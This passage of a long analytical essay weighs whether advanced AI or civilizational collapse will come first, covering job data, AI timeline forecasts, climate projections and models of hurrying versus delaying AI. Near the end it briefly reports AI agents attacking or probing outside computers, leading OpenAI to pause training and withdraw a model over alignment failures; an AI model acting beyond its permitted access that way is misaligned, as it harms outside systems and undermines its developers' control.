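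*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks a similar process into steps. More capable AI leads to wider use, which displaces workers, who then can't afford what they need to survive. The last step depends on policy, because governments can support people who lose their jobs. The paper places much of the risk management at this step.

Several of the harms Kasirzadeh describes already exist, including convincing fake videos and cyberattacks that use AI. It is conjecture that the damage will accumulate faster than people can repair it. Banks and email companies have kept fraud and spam at tolerable levels for decades, though criminals keep finding new methods. Her hypothesis is also hard to test in advance, because a society close to breakdown might look much like one in temporary difficulty.

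### What has happened to jobs so far

If AI were about to overwhelm institutions, the labour market should be one of the first places to show signs of it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) studied about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to matter, such as accounting and teaching. They compared workers' chatbot use with official records of pay and hours, and found no significant effect on either about two years after ChatGPT appeared.

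The most worrying results concern young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use American payroll records to compare jobs where AI can do many of the tasks with jobs where it can do few. Their August 2026 update reports no widespread displacement, but employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Other causes, such as higher interest rates and overhiring by technology companies after the pandemic, may explain part of the gap.

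These findings are compatible, because an employer can stop hiring beginners while keeping its current staff. They are evidence that AI is starting to change who gets work, but they don't yet show the general loss of work that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe. Early data couldn't rule out that later, more capable systems would cause such a loss.

The speed of job losses may matter less than whether new jobs appear. Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which 40% of jobs are lost over 15 years, is alarming because the displaced workers don't find other work. The losses themselves would be a little over 3% a year. American employers already make about 20 million layoffs and dismissals a year, equal to about an eighth of all jobs, and most of the workers affected find new jobs.

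Even very high unemployment doesn't always bring down a state. About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, and the government responded with public works and new welfare programmes. Germany had similar unemployment and lost its democracy that year, but its state became stronger and far more dangerous. Mass unemployment can therefore cause political catastrophe, but the kind depends heavily on a country's existing institutions.

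So far, the visible strain on institutions is small. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and writers' strikes over the use of AI, but he acknowledges that the protests are too small to stop its spread. He also thinks that whether people blame AI for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it. If so, a government could face an angry movement while employment figures still looked normal.

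### How a crisis could change the handling of AI

A society in crisis could, in turn, make worse decisions about AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing kinds of AI could increase other dangers, such as nuclear war and the creation of an uncontrollable AGI. AI can shift power between states, companies and citizens, and damage the information people use to make decisions. A government that had lost its citizens' trust in this way would find it harder to enforce safety rules on the next generation of AI.

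Distrust between countries could make AI development more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that can each develop AI faster by taking less care. The teams take bigger risks when they hate the idea of another team winning, which the researchers call enmity.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two governments are each building a superintelligence. If the first government is careful, it has a 50% chance of finishing ahead, and its system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If it cuts corners, it has an 80% chance of finishing ahead, but its system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The rival's system has a 10% chance either way. Being careful is the better choice only if the government thinks a safe victory for its rival would be at least 61% as good as a safe victory of its own. A war could easily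 make it value a rival's victory less than that. The government would then cut corners, and the total chance of disaster would rise from 7.5% to 18% without any change in the technology.

There is some evidence that war leads to weaker human control. In Ukraine, both sides have jammed the radio signals that drones need, which has encouraged both to develop drones that can follow a target without an operator for the last part of the flight. A cautious army might have tested such weapons for years. These drones are far simpler than a superintelligence, but the pressure to remove the human operator would be similar.

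There is less evidence that scarcity has this effect on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand over more decisions when they fear that rivals will gain an economic or military advantage, and a shortage of food or energy would presumably increase that fear. A government short of money might also have to cut the staff who inspect AI companies. But scarcity could make the largest AI systems too expensive to build, leaving fewer of them to inspect.

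A crisis can also lead rivals to cooperate. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The next year they set up a direct communications link between their capitals and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Cooperation was weaker during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many governments restricted exports of medical supplies, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, and the members of the World Health Organization took until 2025 to adopt an agreement on future pandemics.

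Cooperation seems easier when the danger is plain and every powerful party expects to suffer from it. That gives Pueyo some hope about his own scenario. Rich people can buy protection from floods and food shortages, but he thinks AI would threaten their position too, so they might support reforms they would otherwise oppose. They would have to recognize the threat while they still had the power to change anything. But an AI accident that two governments blamed on each other could easily make cooperation harder by giving both a reason to build AI faster.

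## What forecasts say about which would come first

Published forecasts for advanced AI range from next year to after 2100. Forecasts of collapse are much rarer, and most give a temperature or a historical pattern rather than a year. The few that give a year are for events much less severe than collapse.

### The dates for AI

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives the earliest dates. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. By early 2026 the group thought this was too early, but in November it returned to 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that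 AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July, about 1,900 people were answering the main question on AGI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast.

| Forecast (2026) | What has to exist | Median date | Condition |
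|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that makes a company's human AI researchers unnecessary | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, weaker question, July | AI that passes several set tests, including a conversation test | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, stronger question, July | AI that passes harder tests and can also assemble a model car | October 2032 | None |
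| Superforecasters, April–May | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Expert panel, April–May | The same | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The condition in the last two rows makes AGI seem closer than the panel expects. The median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's forecast implies very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance of none this century.

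Differing definitions can't explain the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. The AI Futures Project is forecasting a harder target, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, yet gives it about an even chance more than twenty years sooner. However, the panel answered half a year earlier, before the evidence that led the group to change its dates. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

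### How the shortest dates are worked out

In August the AI Futures Project described a simple way to date an "automated coder", AI that a company would sooner keep than its human programmers. Let U be the number of times faster AI makes those programmers. The method assumes that U − 1 doubles every D months, so the wait is

D × log₂[(U at the target − 1) / (U today − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, guessed that U was 2, that U would have to reach 20, and that D was 5 months. That gives a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, ending in May 2028. If U was really 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study of programmers, the date is only a year later, in May 2029. If U was 2 but D is 10 months, the date moves to early 2030.

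The result depends mostly on D, and the evidence for D is poor. It comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved enormously since, but there is no particular reason to think people have become better at estimating its effect on them.

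METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete on half its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026, METR found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. The AI Futures Project now gives this trend less weight because nobody knows what task length AI would have to reach before it could replace programmers. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that length by the spring.

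The group moved its forecast to 2027 mainly because of one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The blogger thezvi quotes the conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it at present.

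Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. If software normally supplies a share s of progress, and only software speeds up, then software must advance k times as fast, where

sk + (1 − s) = 2, or k = 1 + 1/s.

If s is a half, k is 3, and if s is two-thirds, k is 2.5, which matches Cotra's range. But researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows only with the square root of labour, so a k between 2 and 3 requires researchers who work 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that the figure today may be about 10. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model put it at about 12 on average,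 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The agreement is striking but not very strong evidence, because the figure of 12 comes from informal polls of the kind that misled the programmers in 2025. Cotra says that if the acceleration did reinforce itself, a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues compared several methods, which gave dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods extrapolate from Anthropic's figures or METR's analysis of them, so they are not fully independent. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had put the chance of a speed-up as large as METR's estimate by November at under 4%. Either progress has been faster than the model predicted or METR's estimate is too high.

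These forecasts can shift by a year in one quarter, so they are too unstable to plan around to the month. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Two months earlier, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

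### Reasons to doubt that the acceleration will sustain itself

METR's estimate depends on how one does the analysis. In its main analysis, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

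Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying the details would show rivals how to go faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold the evidence, but everyone else then has to rely on METR's judgement.

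The companies' own reports have been more cautious than the forecasters. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR later calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report, so the public statement was only narrowly true. McCandlish agrees that AI is accelerating the research, but he reads METR as concluding that it can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense would require AI that can, and until then people set the pace for part of the work.

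In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts the explosion on more general grounds, partly because ideas tend to get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, but progress per unit of research effort fell eighteen-fold, and the industry made up the difference with far more people and money. He doesn't think machines would escape this, because easy discoveries become scarce whoever is doing the research.

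He also points out how fast intelligence would have to grow. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, but in one of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's models it does so in under 18 months. A single bottleneck could prevent such fast growth. In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022) describes an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the processes can run faster and the rest can't. However fast those nine-tenths become, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times faster.

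This is a good argument against machines thousands of times more intelligent than people arriving within months. It is much weaker against AGI or the superhuman researcher, because neither needs growth on that scale. Progress ten times faster would still fit a decade of AI advances into a year. The history of chips can also support the other side, since chips kept improving for four decades as the research effort grew, and AI is a way to increase that effort. In Chan and colleagues' account, r concerns whether the effort would grow fast enough. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it admits that its understanding changed several times as it learned more. Thorstad could fairly reply that one fast year is no evidence about the next five.

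### What climate projections date

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly comparison of emissions with climate goals. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the latest figures. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 Gt of carbon dioxide in 2025. That was 0.1 Gt less than in 2024, too small a difference to show whether emissions have peaked. UNEP gives several possible futures:

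| If governments | Warming |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C by 2100, and rising |
| Carry out their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | About 2.1°C |
| Cut emissions 45% by 2035 and 69% by 2040 | A peak of 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century, then perhaps back to 1.5°C by 2100 |

None of these rows is a prediction of what governments will do, and UNEP does not estimate how likely each one is. The last row looks unlikely because fully implementing the latest pledges would cut emissions by only 11–15% by 2035. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, and NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* reports that it should cross 1.5°C within a few years. According to UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than even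 the most optimistic forecasts.

Scientists usually express tipping points as temperatures instead of dates. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by the climate scientist Tim Lenton, puts the threshold for warm-water coral reefs at about 1.2°C, which the world has passed. According to the report, widespread dieback of the Amazon could begin at 1.5–2°C if people keep clearing the forest. If warming rose in a straight line from 1.4°C now to 2.8°C in 2100, it would reach 1.5°C in about 2032 and 2°C in about 2058. The full effects could come long after a threshold is crossed. The Greenland ice sheet, for example, could pass its point of no return this century and take thousands of years to melt.

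In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water towards northern Europe would collapse between 2025 and 2095, most likely around 2057. They used sea surface temperatures to detect the fluctuations that precede a tipping point. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had already expressed medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated this kind of calculation with different data sets and assumptions and got dates from 2050 to 8065. The date is as sensitive to the fit as von Foerster's was. A collapse in 2057 would devastate farming in some regions but wouldn't necessarily bring down the societies that depend on it.

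Research is thinnest on that last step, from physical damage to the failure of societies. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues noted that none of the fourteen special reports the IPCC had published was about catastrophic climate change. They also cited a text analysis of IPCC reports, which found that warming of 3°C or more received less attention than its likelihood deserved. One reason is that governments asked scientists about the Paris Agreement targets. The paper's best-known estimate is that, with high emissions and population growth, about two billion people could live in places with an average temperature above 29°C by 2070, up from about 30 million at the time of the paper.

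The lack of a published probability of climate collapse is not evidence that the probability is either low or high. Kemp and colleagues wanted more research because nobody knew how likely collapse was.

### A social crisis with a date

Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to history, made the best-known dated forecast of social breakdown. In a 2010 letter to the journal *Nature*, he predicted that political instability in the United States and western Europe would peak in the years around 2020.

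Turchin's theory, which builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, combines three pressures. Ordinary people's wages grow more slowly than the economy. The number of rich people grows, as does the number of people who want positions of power, while the number of positions stays about the same. The state runs into debt and loses the public's trust. Turchin considers the second pressure the most dangerous, because disappointed members of the elite have the education and connections to organize a revolt. If 120 people compete for 100 posts, 20 are disappointed. Doubling the number of competitors to 240 raises the number disappointed to 140, seven times as many.

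He multiplies the three pressures to get an index of political stress, so a 50% increase in each makes the index about 3.4 times as high. He also noticed that violence in America had peaked about every 50 years, around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which would put the next peak in about 2020.

Few ten-year forecasts by social scientists have turned out as well as this one. In 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked it and found that riots and demonstrations against the government had increased in the United States and much of western Europe, as predicted. A few months later a crowd stormed the US Capitol.

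His critics doubt that the theory deserves the credit. Three peaks are very few from which to establish a cycle, and the cycle should also have peaked around 1820, which was a calm time. The elite is hard to define, so a researcher has some freedom to choose a measure that fits. Historians also distrust attempts to code complicated societies as numbers. In 2021 Turchin and his co-authors retracted a paper on a different question, about religion, that used his historical database, after critics showed that the results depended on treating missing records as evidence of absence.

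A bigger problem with using Turchin's forecast to judge which would come first is that he predicted unrest, which usually falls far short of collapse. The United States went through unrest around 1920 and 1970 and later grew richer. The present crisis isn't a collapse either, because American courts, farms and power stations still work. His theory does suggest that AI could prolong the crisis, since replacing lawyers and analysts would leave more graduates without the careers they expected.

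Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on the history of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. Kemp calls states and empires Goliaths because they rest on domination and are more fragile than they look. He argues that inequality lets a small group take control of wealth and decisions. The society becomes corrupt and weak, and eventually falls to a drought or invasion it could once have survived. Many ordinary people were better off after a collapse because they no longer paid taxes to rulers who gave them little in return. Kemp thinks a modern collapse would be far worse, because few people could feed themselves without the global economy and because states have nuclear weapons.

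He regards self-destruction as the most likely outcome but says nobody can put a date on it. His evidence is better suited to explaining why societies become fragile than to estimating a yearly risk, because none of the 400 societies had antibiotics, a world grain market or hydrogen bombs.

### Reading the dates together

AI forecasts estimate when a capability will arrive, not when it will lead to cures or disasters. Climate projections describe what would happen under certain policies, and historians of collapse describe conditions that make it more likely. A forecast of advanced AI in 2027 and a projection of 2.8°C of warming by 2100 therefore don't show that AI would come 73 years before collapse, because the first date marks the start of one process and the second is an arbitrary point in another.

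A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced probabilities of catastrophe by a given year, which are easier to compare. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, and the median specialist gave 20%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these come to about 0.12% and 0.29% a year, well below the 1% used earlier to illustrate the two-clock model. For each of four possible AI arrival dates, the table shows the chance that such a catastrophe would come first, counting from December 2026, and the warming by that date on the straight line to 2.8°C.

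| AI arrives | Warming by then | Catastrophe first, at 0.12% a year | At 0.29% a year | At 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1.4°C | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| October 2032 | 1.5°C | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| Mid-2050 | 1.9°C | 3% | 7% | 21% |
| End of 2100 | 2.8°C | 8% | 19% | 52% |

If advanced AI arrives by the early 2030s, it will almost certainly come before collapse. Even a pessimist about civilization would have to put the yearly risk of collapse above 10% to expect otherwise. Warming over the next six years will hurt many people, but it will be close to today's level. On such short timelines, the important questions are what AI does when it arrives and whether societies under strain can manage it.

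If AI timelines are long, it is unclear which would come first. By 2050 warming could be near 2°C and some ice sheets may have passed their thresholds, and the order depends heavily on the yearly risk of collapse, which nobody knows well. The median expert on the institute's panel should therefore take the possibility that collapse comes first much more seriously than Lifland should, even if they agree completely about the climate.

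The tournament's figures could either understate or overstate the risk of a collapse before advanced AI. They are based on deaths, so they leave out a collapse in which governments and trade failed but most people survived. They also include catastrophes caused by AI, which could hardly come before advanced AI. Specialists in AI put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. Spreading the risk evenly over time is also wrong, because damage from warming grows. The risk from climate is probably lower than average in the next decade and higher after 2050, which strengthens the case for AI coming first if it arrives soon and weakens it if it arrives much later.

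### A date that people can change

The AI Futures Project now says explicitly that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them closer to the earliest likely dates than to predictions of what will happen. Events in 2026 showed that developers sometimes move more slowly than that. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and stopped more of it in September, after its agents had attacked or probed outside computers. It then withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *AI #188*, the blogger thezvi attributes the withdrawal to alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably do what its makers intended.

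So far these pauses have caused delays of weeks rather than years. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2, by late November. The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down won support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, but not from President Trump or the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. METR's report shows that Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei, its chief executive, was asking for restraint.

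A general slowdown in AI development would have to be long to have much effect on which comes first. If the superhuman researcher were due in September 2027 and every company halved its pace from now on, it would arrive in June 2028 instead. At a 1% yearly risk of collapse, that delay would raise the chance of collapse coming first by less than one percentage point. A ban lasting until 2050 would raise it by about 20 points. The case for or against slowing down therefore has to rest mostly on how dangerous AI is, and only slightly on the risk that civilization will collapse first.

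Governments can also change the timing of climate change. The difference between 2.8°C and 2.1°C of warming in UNEP's projections depends mostly on whether they keep their promises.

### What would change the comparison

The short AI dates will be easy to test. If companies don't slow down and there is still no superhuman researcher by the end of 2028, every method Lifland and colleagues used will have given a date that was too early. An earlier test is whether other developers show the same acceleration. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, Anthropic has promised its own analysis, and OpenAI has proposed a common measure based on how well new models predict text before any further training. If the speed-up stayed near 1.4 across all companies, the dates in the 2030s would look more plausible than those in 2027. If AI began to make the important discoveries about training without human help,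 Thorstad's doubts would matter less for AGI, though they would still apply to what came after it.

One more hot year should do little to change forecasts of collapse, because every projection already includes it. If harvests failed in several large grain exporters in the same season and lasting export bans followed, that would be much stronger evidence. So would a weakening of the Atlantic circulation, measured directly by ocean instruments. Protests in rich countries, however large, are weak evidence of collapse. If a country that makes chips or chipmaking machines could no longer collect taxes or keep its ports open, that would be strong evidence, and it would also delay AI.

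Forecasters could also ask directly which would come first. The institute's panel gave dates for AGI, and four years earlier a different group gave probabilities of catastrophe. Nobody seems to have asked the same people for the chance that a tenth of humanity will die before AGI exists.

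## Whether other dangers are a reason to hurry or delay AI

I. J. Good thought humanity needed a superintelligence early to survive, and Eric Schmidt would rather bet on AI than constrain it. Other dangers are a good reason to hurry only if the risk people face each year without superintelligence is large enough compared with how much safer another year of work would make superintelligence.

### State risks and step risks

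In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts, which is a reason for speed. For example, people run some risk of an asteroid impact every year until they can deflect asteroids, so learning how sooner reduces their total risk. A step risk is concentrated in a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Waiting doesn't add to it, and preparation can reduce it.

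Bostrom also asked in what order dangerous technologies should arrive. He expected that a superintelligence sharing human aims would virtually eliminate natural risks and protect people from other inventions. If advanced nanotechnology and superintelligence each carried a 10% risk, people who developed nanotechnology first would have to survive both, for a total risk of 19%. If superintelligence came first and made nanotechnology safe, the total would be 10%.

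This is an argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology, but governments could also achieve that order by holding nanotechnology back. Bostrom calls the general policy of slowing down dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones differential technological development. He did not want to rush AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on his book, he thought faster computer hardware was probably bad because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. He judged that the state risks of waiting were low compared with AI's step risk.

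### McAleese's estimate

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. He compared this with the estimates for other dangers in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

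| Danger | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe in a century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 points |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 points |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 points |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.033 points |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.033 points |
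| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 0.02 points |

On these figures, climate change is a very poor reason to hurry. A year's delay would add 0.001 percentage points of climate risk but remove 1 point of AI risk, a thousand times as much. Natural risks, nuclear war and environmental damage together add only about 0.003 points a year. McAleese thought people could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk, and at that rate the total would be about 3%.

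He considered dangerous new technologies a stronger reason for haste. The risks in the last three rows add up to about 8% over a century, close to the 10% that Ord gave for AI. But a one-year delay adds only that year's risk. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, the risk in each year is about 0.08%, still less than a tenth of what McAleese expects a year of research to gain.

All these numbers are guesses made between 2020 and 2022. Nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research reduces the risk from superintelligence. McAleese argues that each guess only needs to be within a factor of ten, because the risks differ by more than that. This argument supports his conclusion about climate change well, but it is much weaker for the new technologies.

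### The break-even point

McAleese compares the two changes in risk directly, which slightly favours haste. If AI has an even chance of causing a catastrophe, half of the worlds that avoid a plague by hurrying will then be lost to AI. Damon Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, corrects for this. Let p be the risk from launching a superintelligence, and let c now be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from everything else. The chance of surviving both after a wait of t years is

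e^(−ct) × (1 − p).

Waiting raises this chance if p falls by more than c(1 − p) a year. When p is 50% and falling by one percentage point a year, hurrying makes sense only if c is above 2%. The table gives the break-even point for smaller values of c.

| Dangers other than AI | c, per year | Fall in p needed to justify a year's wait, if p is 50% | If p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change alone | 0.001% | 0.0005 points | 0.0009 points |
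| All the state risks McAleese counts | 0.003% | 0.002 points | 0.003 points |
| Those and the new technologies, spread over a century | 0.09% | 0.05 points | 0.08 points |
| The same, with all the new-technology risk in ten years | 0.9% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| A 1% yearly risk of collapse, if every collapse were permanent | 1% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |

McAleese's guess that a year of research gains one point is above every figure in the table, so waiting would be better in every case. If a year gained only 0.1 points, a tenth of his guess, haste would be better in the last two rows. Climate change alone would justify haste only if research achieved almost nothing.

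Even productive research would not justify delaying AI forever. Suppose the gain from research started at one percentage point a year and shrank by 10% each year as researchers solved the easier problems. If the new-technology risk were spread over a century, waiting would stop being worthwhile after about 28 years.

Binder also worked out how much AI risk people should eventually accept if safety work lowers it by a fixed fraction each year. If the fraction is 10% and c is 0.1%, they should launch when the risk has fallen to about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, that would take roughly 38 years. A government afraid of being destroyed in a war might think c was 1% for itself, and would then launch at about 9%, after 17 years. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8% could therefore make everyone less safe, because it might persuade that government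 to launch when the rest of the world would be better off waiting.

### A danger with a date

The argument for haste is strongest when the risk from a new technology is concentrated in the near future rather than spread over a century. Suppose a biological technology with an 8% risk of existential catastrophe is due within months, and a superintelligence with a 50% risk could arrive just before it and make it safe. Launching the superintelligence at once gives a 50% chance of survival. Waiting a year would lower the AI risk to 49%, but people would first have to survive the biological technology, so their overall chance would be 0.92 × 0.51, or about 47%.

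A short delay would therefore be worse than no delay. But alignment research would offset the loss after a little over four years, and after ten years the chance of survival would be about 55%. Someone who expected such a technology very soon should want to either launch it immediately or wait several years.

Nobody knows when the next dangerous technology will arrive, and AI could make it arrive sooner. If each step towards superintelligence also made biological weapons easier to build, superintelligence might not arrive before those weapons even if AI development were hurried. It would be safer to speed up vaccine development and restrict dangerous laboratory work, which would reduce the biological risk without shortening the time available for alignment research.

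### What McAleese's comparison leaves out

McAleese counts only existential catastrophes. A famine that killed a billion people would not count if humanity later recovered, and neither would most versions of the "broken world" that Steel and colleagues describe. Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate therefore doesn't measure how much harm climate change will do. Anyone who also wants to prevent recoverable disasters has more reason to want AI's help early, but also more reason to fear an AI accident that kills a billion people.

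Adding up the dangers separately also leaves out their effects on one another. McAleese mentions that war and climate change could make countries less willing to cooperate on AI. Suppose such crises added 0.3 points of AI risk during each year of delay. That would be 300 times Ord's figure for the direct risk from climate change, yet a year of research would still lower the total risk by 0.7 points. Delay would be a mistake only if the crises cancelled nearly all the benefit of the research.

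The comparison also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end the other dangers. If it removed only half of them, the benefit of getting it a year earlier would be half as large. A superintelligence that faithfully served one government might do even less to prevent war, particularly if a rival government had one too.

### An argument from silence

Some people think the risks of waiting are much larger than Ord's estimates, because there are at least 10^22 stars within view and astronomers have found no sign that an alien civilization has colonized any of them. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads through space must therefore be extremely hard. Robin Hanson named this obstacle the Great Filter.

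If the hard step is the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If it lies ahead, something usually stops civilizations at about our stage. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei argues that the cause is unlikely to be a superintelligence that kills its makers and takes over the galaxy, because astronomers would see the machines' expansion as easily as a civilization's own. This should make people more worried about other dangers, especially unknown ones that come before AI, and so more willing to hurry AI development.

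She also gives a reason to think the filter lies ahead. A universe in which life begins often but always dies out before it spreads would contain far more civilizations at our stage than one in which life almost never begins. Some philosophers conclude that we are more likely to be in the first kind of universe, though others reject this way of reasoning from one's own existence.

Other members of the reading group replied that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving its planet, and that the known dangers don't look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilization. Using the filter to argue for haste has a further problem, because if building a superintelligence reliably got civilizations past it, some would presumably have done so, and astronomers might have seen the results. Kenzi Amodei accepts that her argument makes AI look harder to build. If it is harder to build, hurrying might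 use up resources people need for more ordinary protection.

### Whether safety would last

Thorstad questions the belief that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period that will be followed by lasting safety. Much of the importance of reducing existential risk depends on this belief. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity would survive about four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one. If the risk fell almost to zero after this century, getting through it could lead to millions of years of civilization.

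The case for hurrying assumes that superintelligence would end the dangerous period. If it would only replace old dangers with new ones, such as wars between AI systems, rushing towards it would gain much less. Thorstad's criticism also weakens the longtermist case for delay, which rests on protecting a very long future. Someone who expects the danger to continue should give relatively more weight to people alive in the next few decades.

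According to a summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, he considers an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner the best argument for a time of perils. In the model, people accept more danger while they are poor because they want faster growth. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, a path economists call a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this change a "pivot to safety" and describes it as consistent with data showing that societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth as they get richer.

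### How faster growth could lower the risk

Aschenbrenner developed the model further with the economist Philip Trammell. Their 2024 paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, gives two reasons why faster technological progress could lower total risk even if it raised annual risk. People would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and they would sooner become rich enough to pay for safety.

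For example, suppose the dangerous period ends once technology is four times as good as today, and the state risk until then is 0.2% a year. If technology improves by 2% a year, the period lasts 70 years and the total risk is about 13%. At 4% a year, it lasts 35 years and the risk is about 7%. If technology stopped improving, the period would never end, and a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

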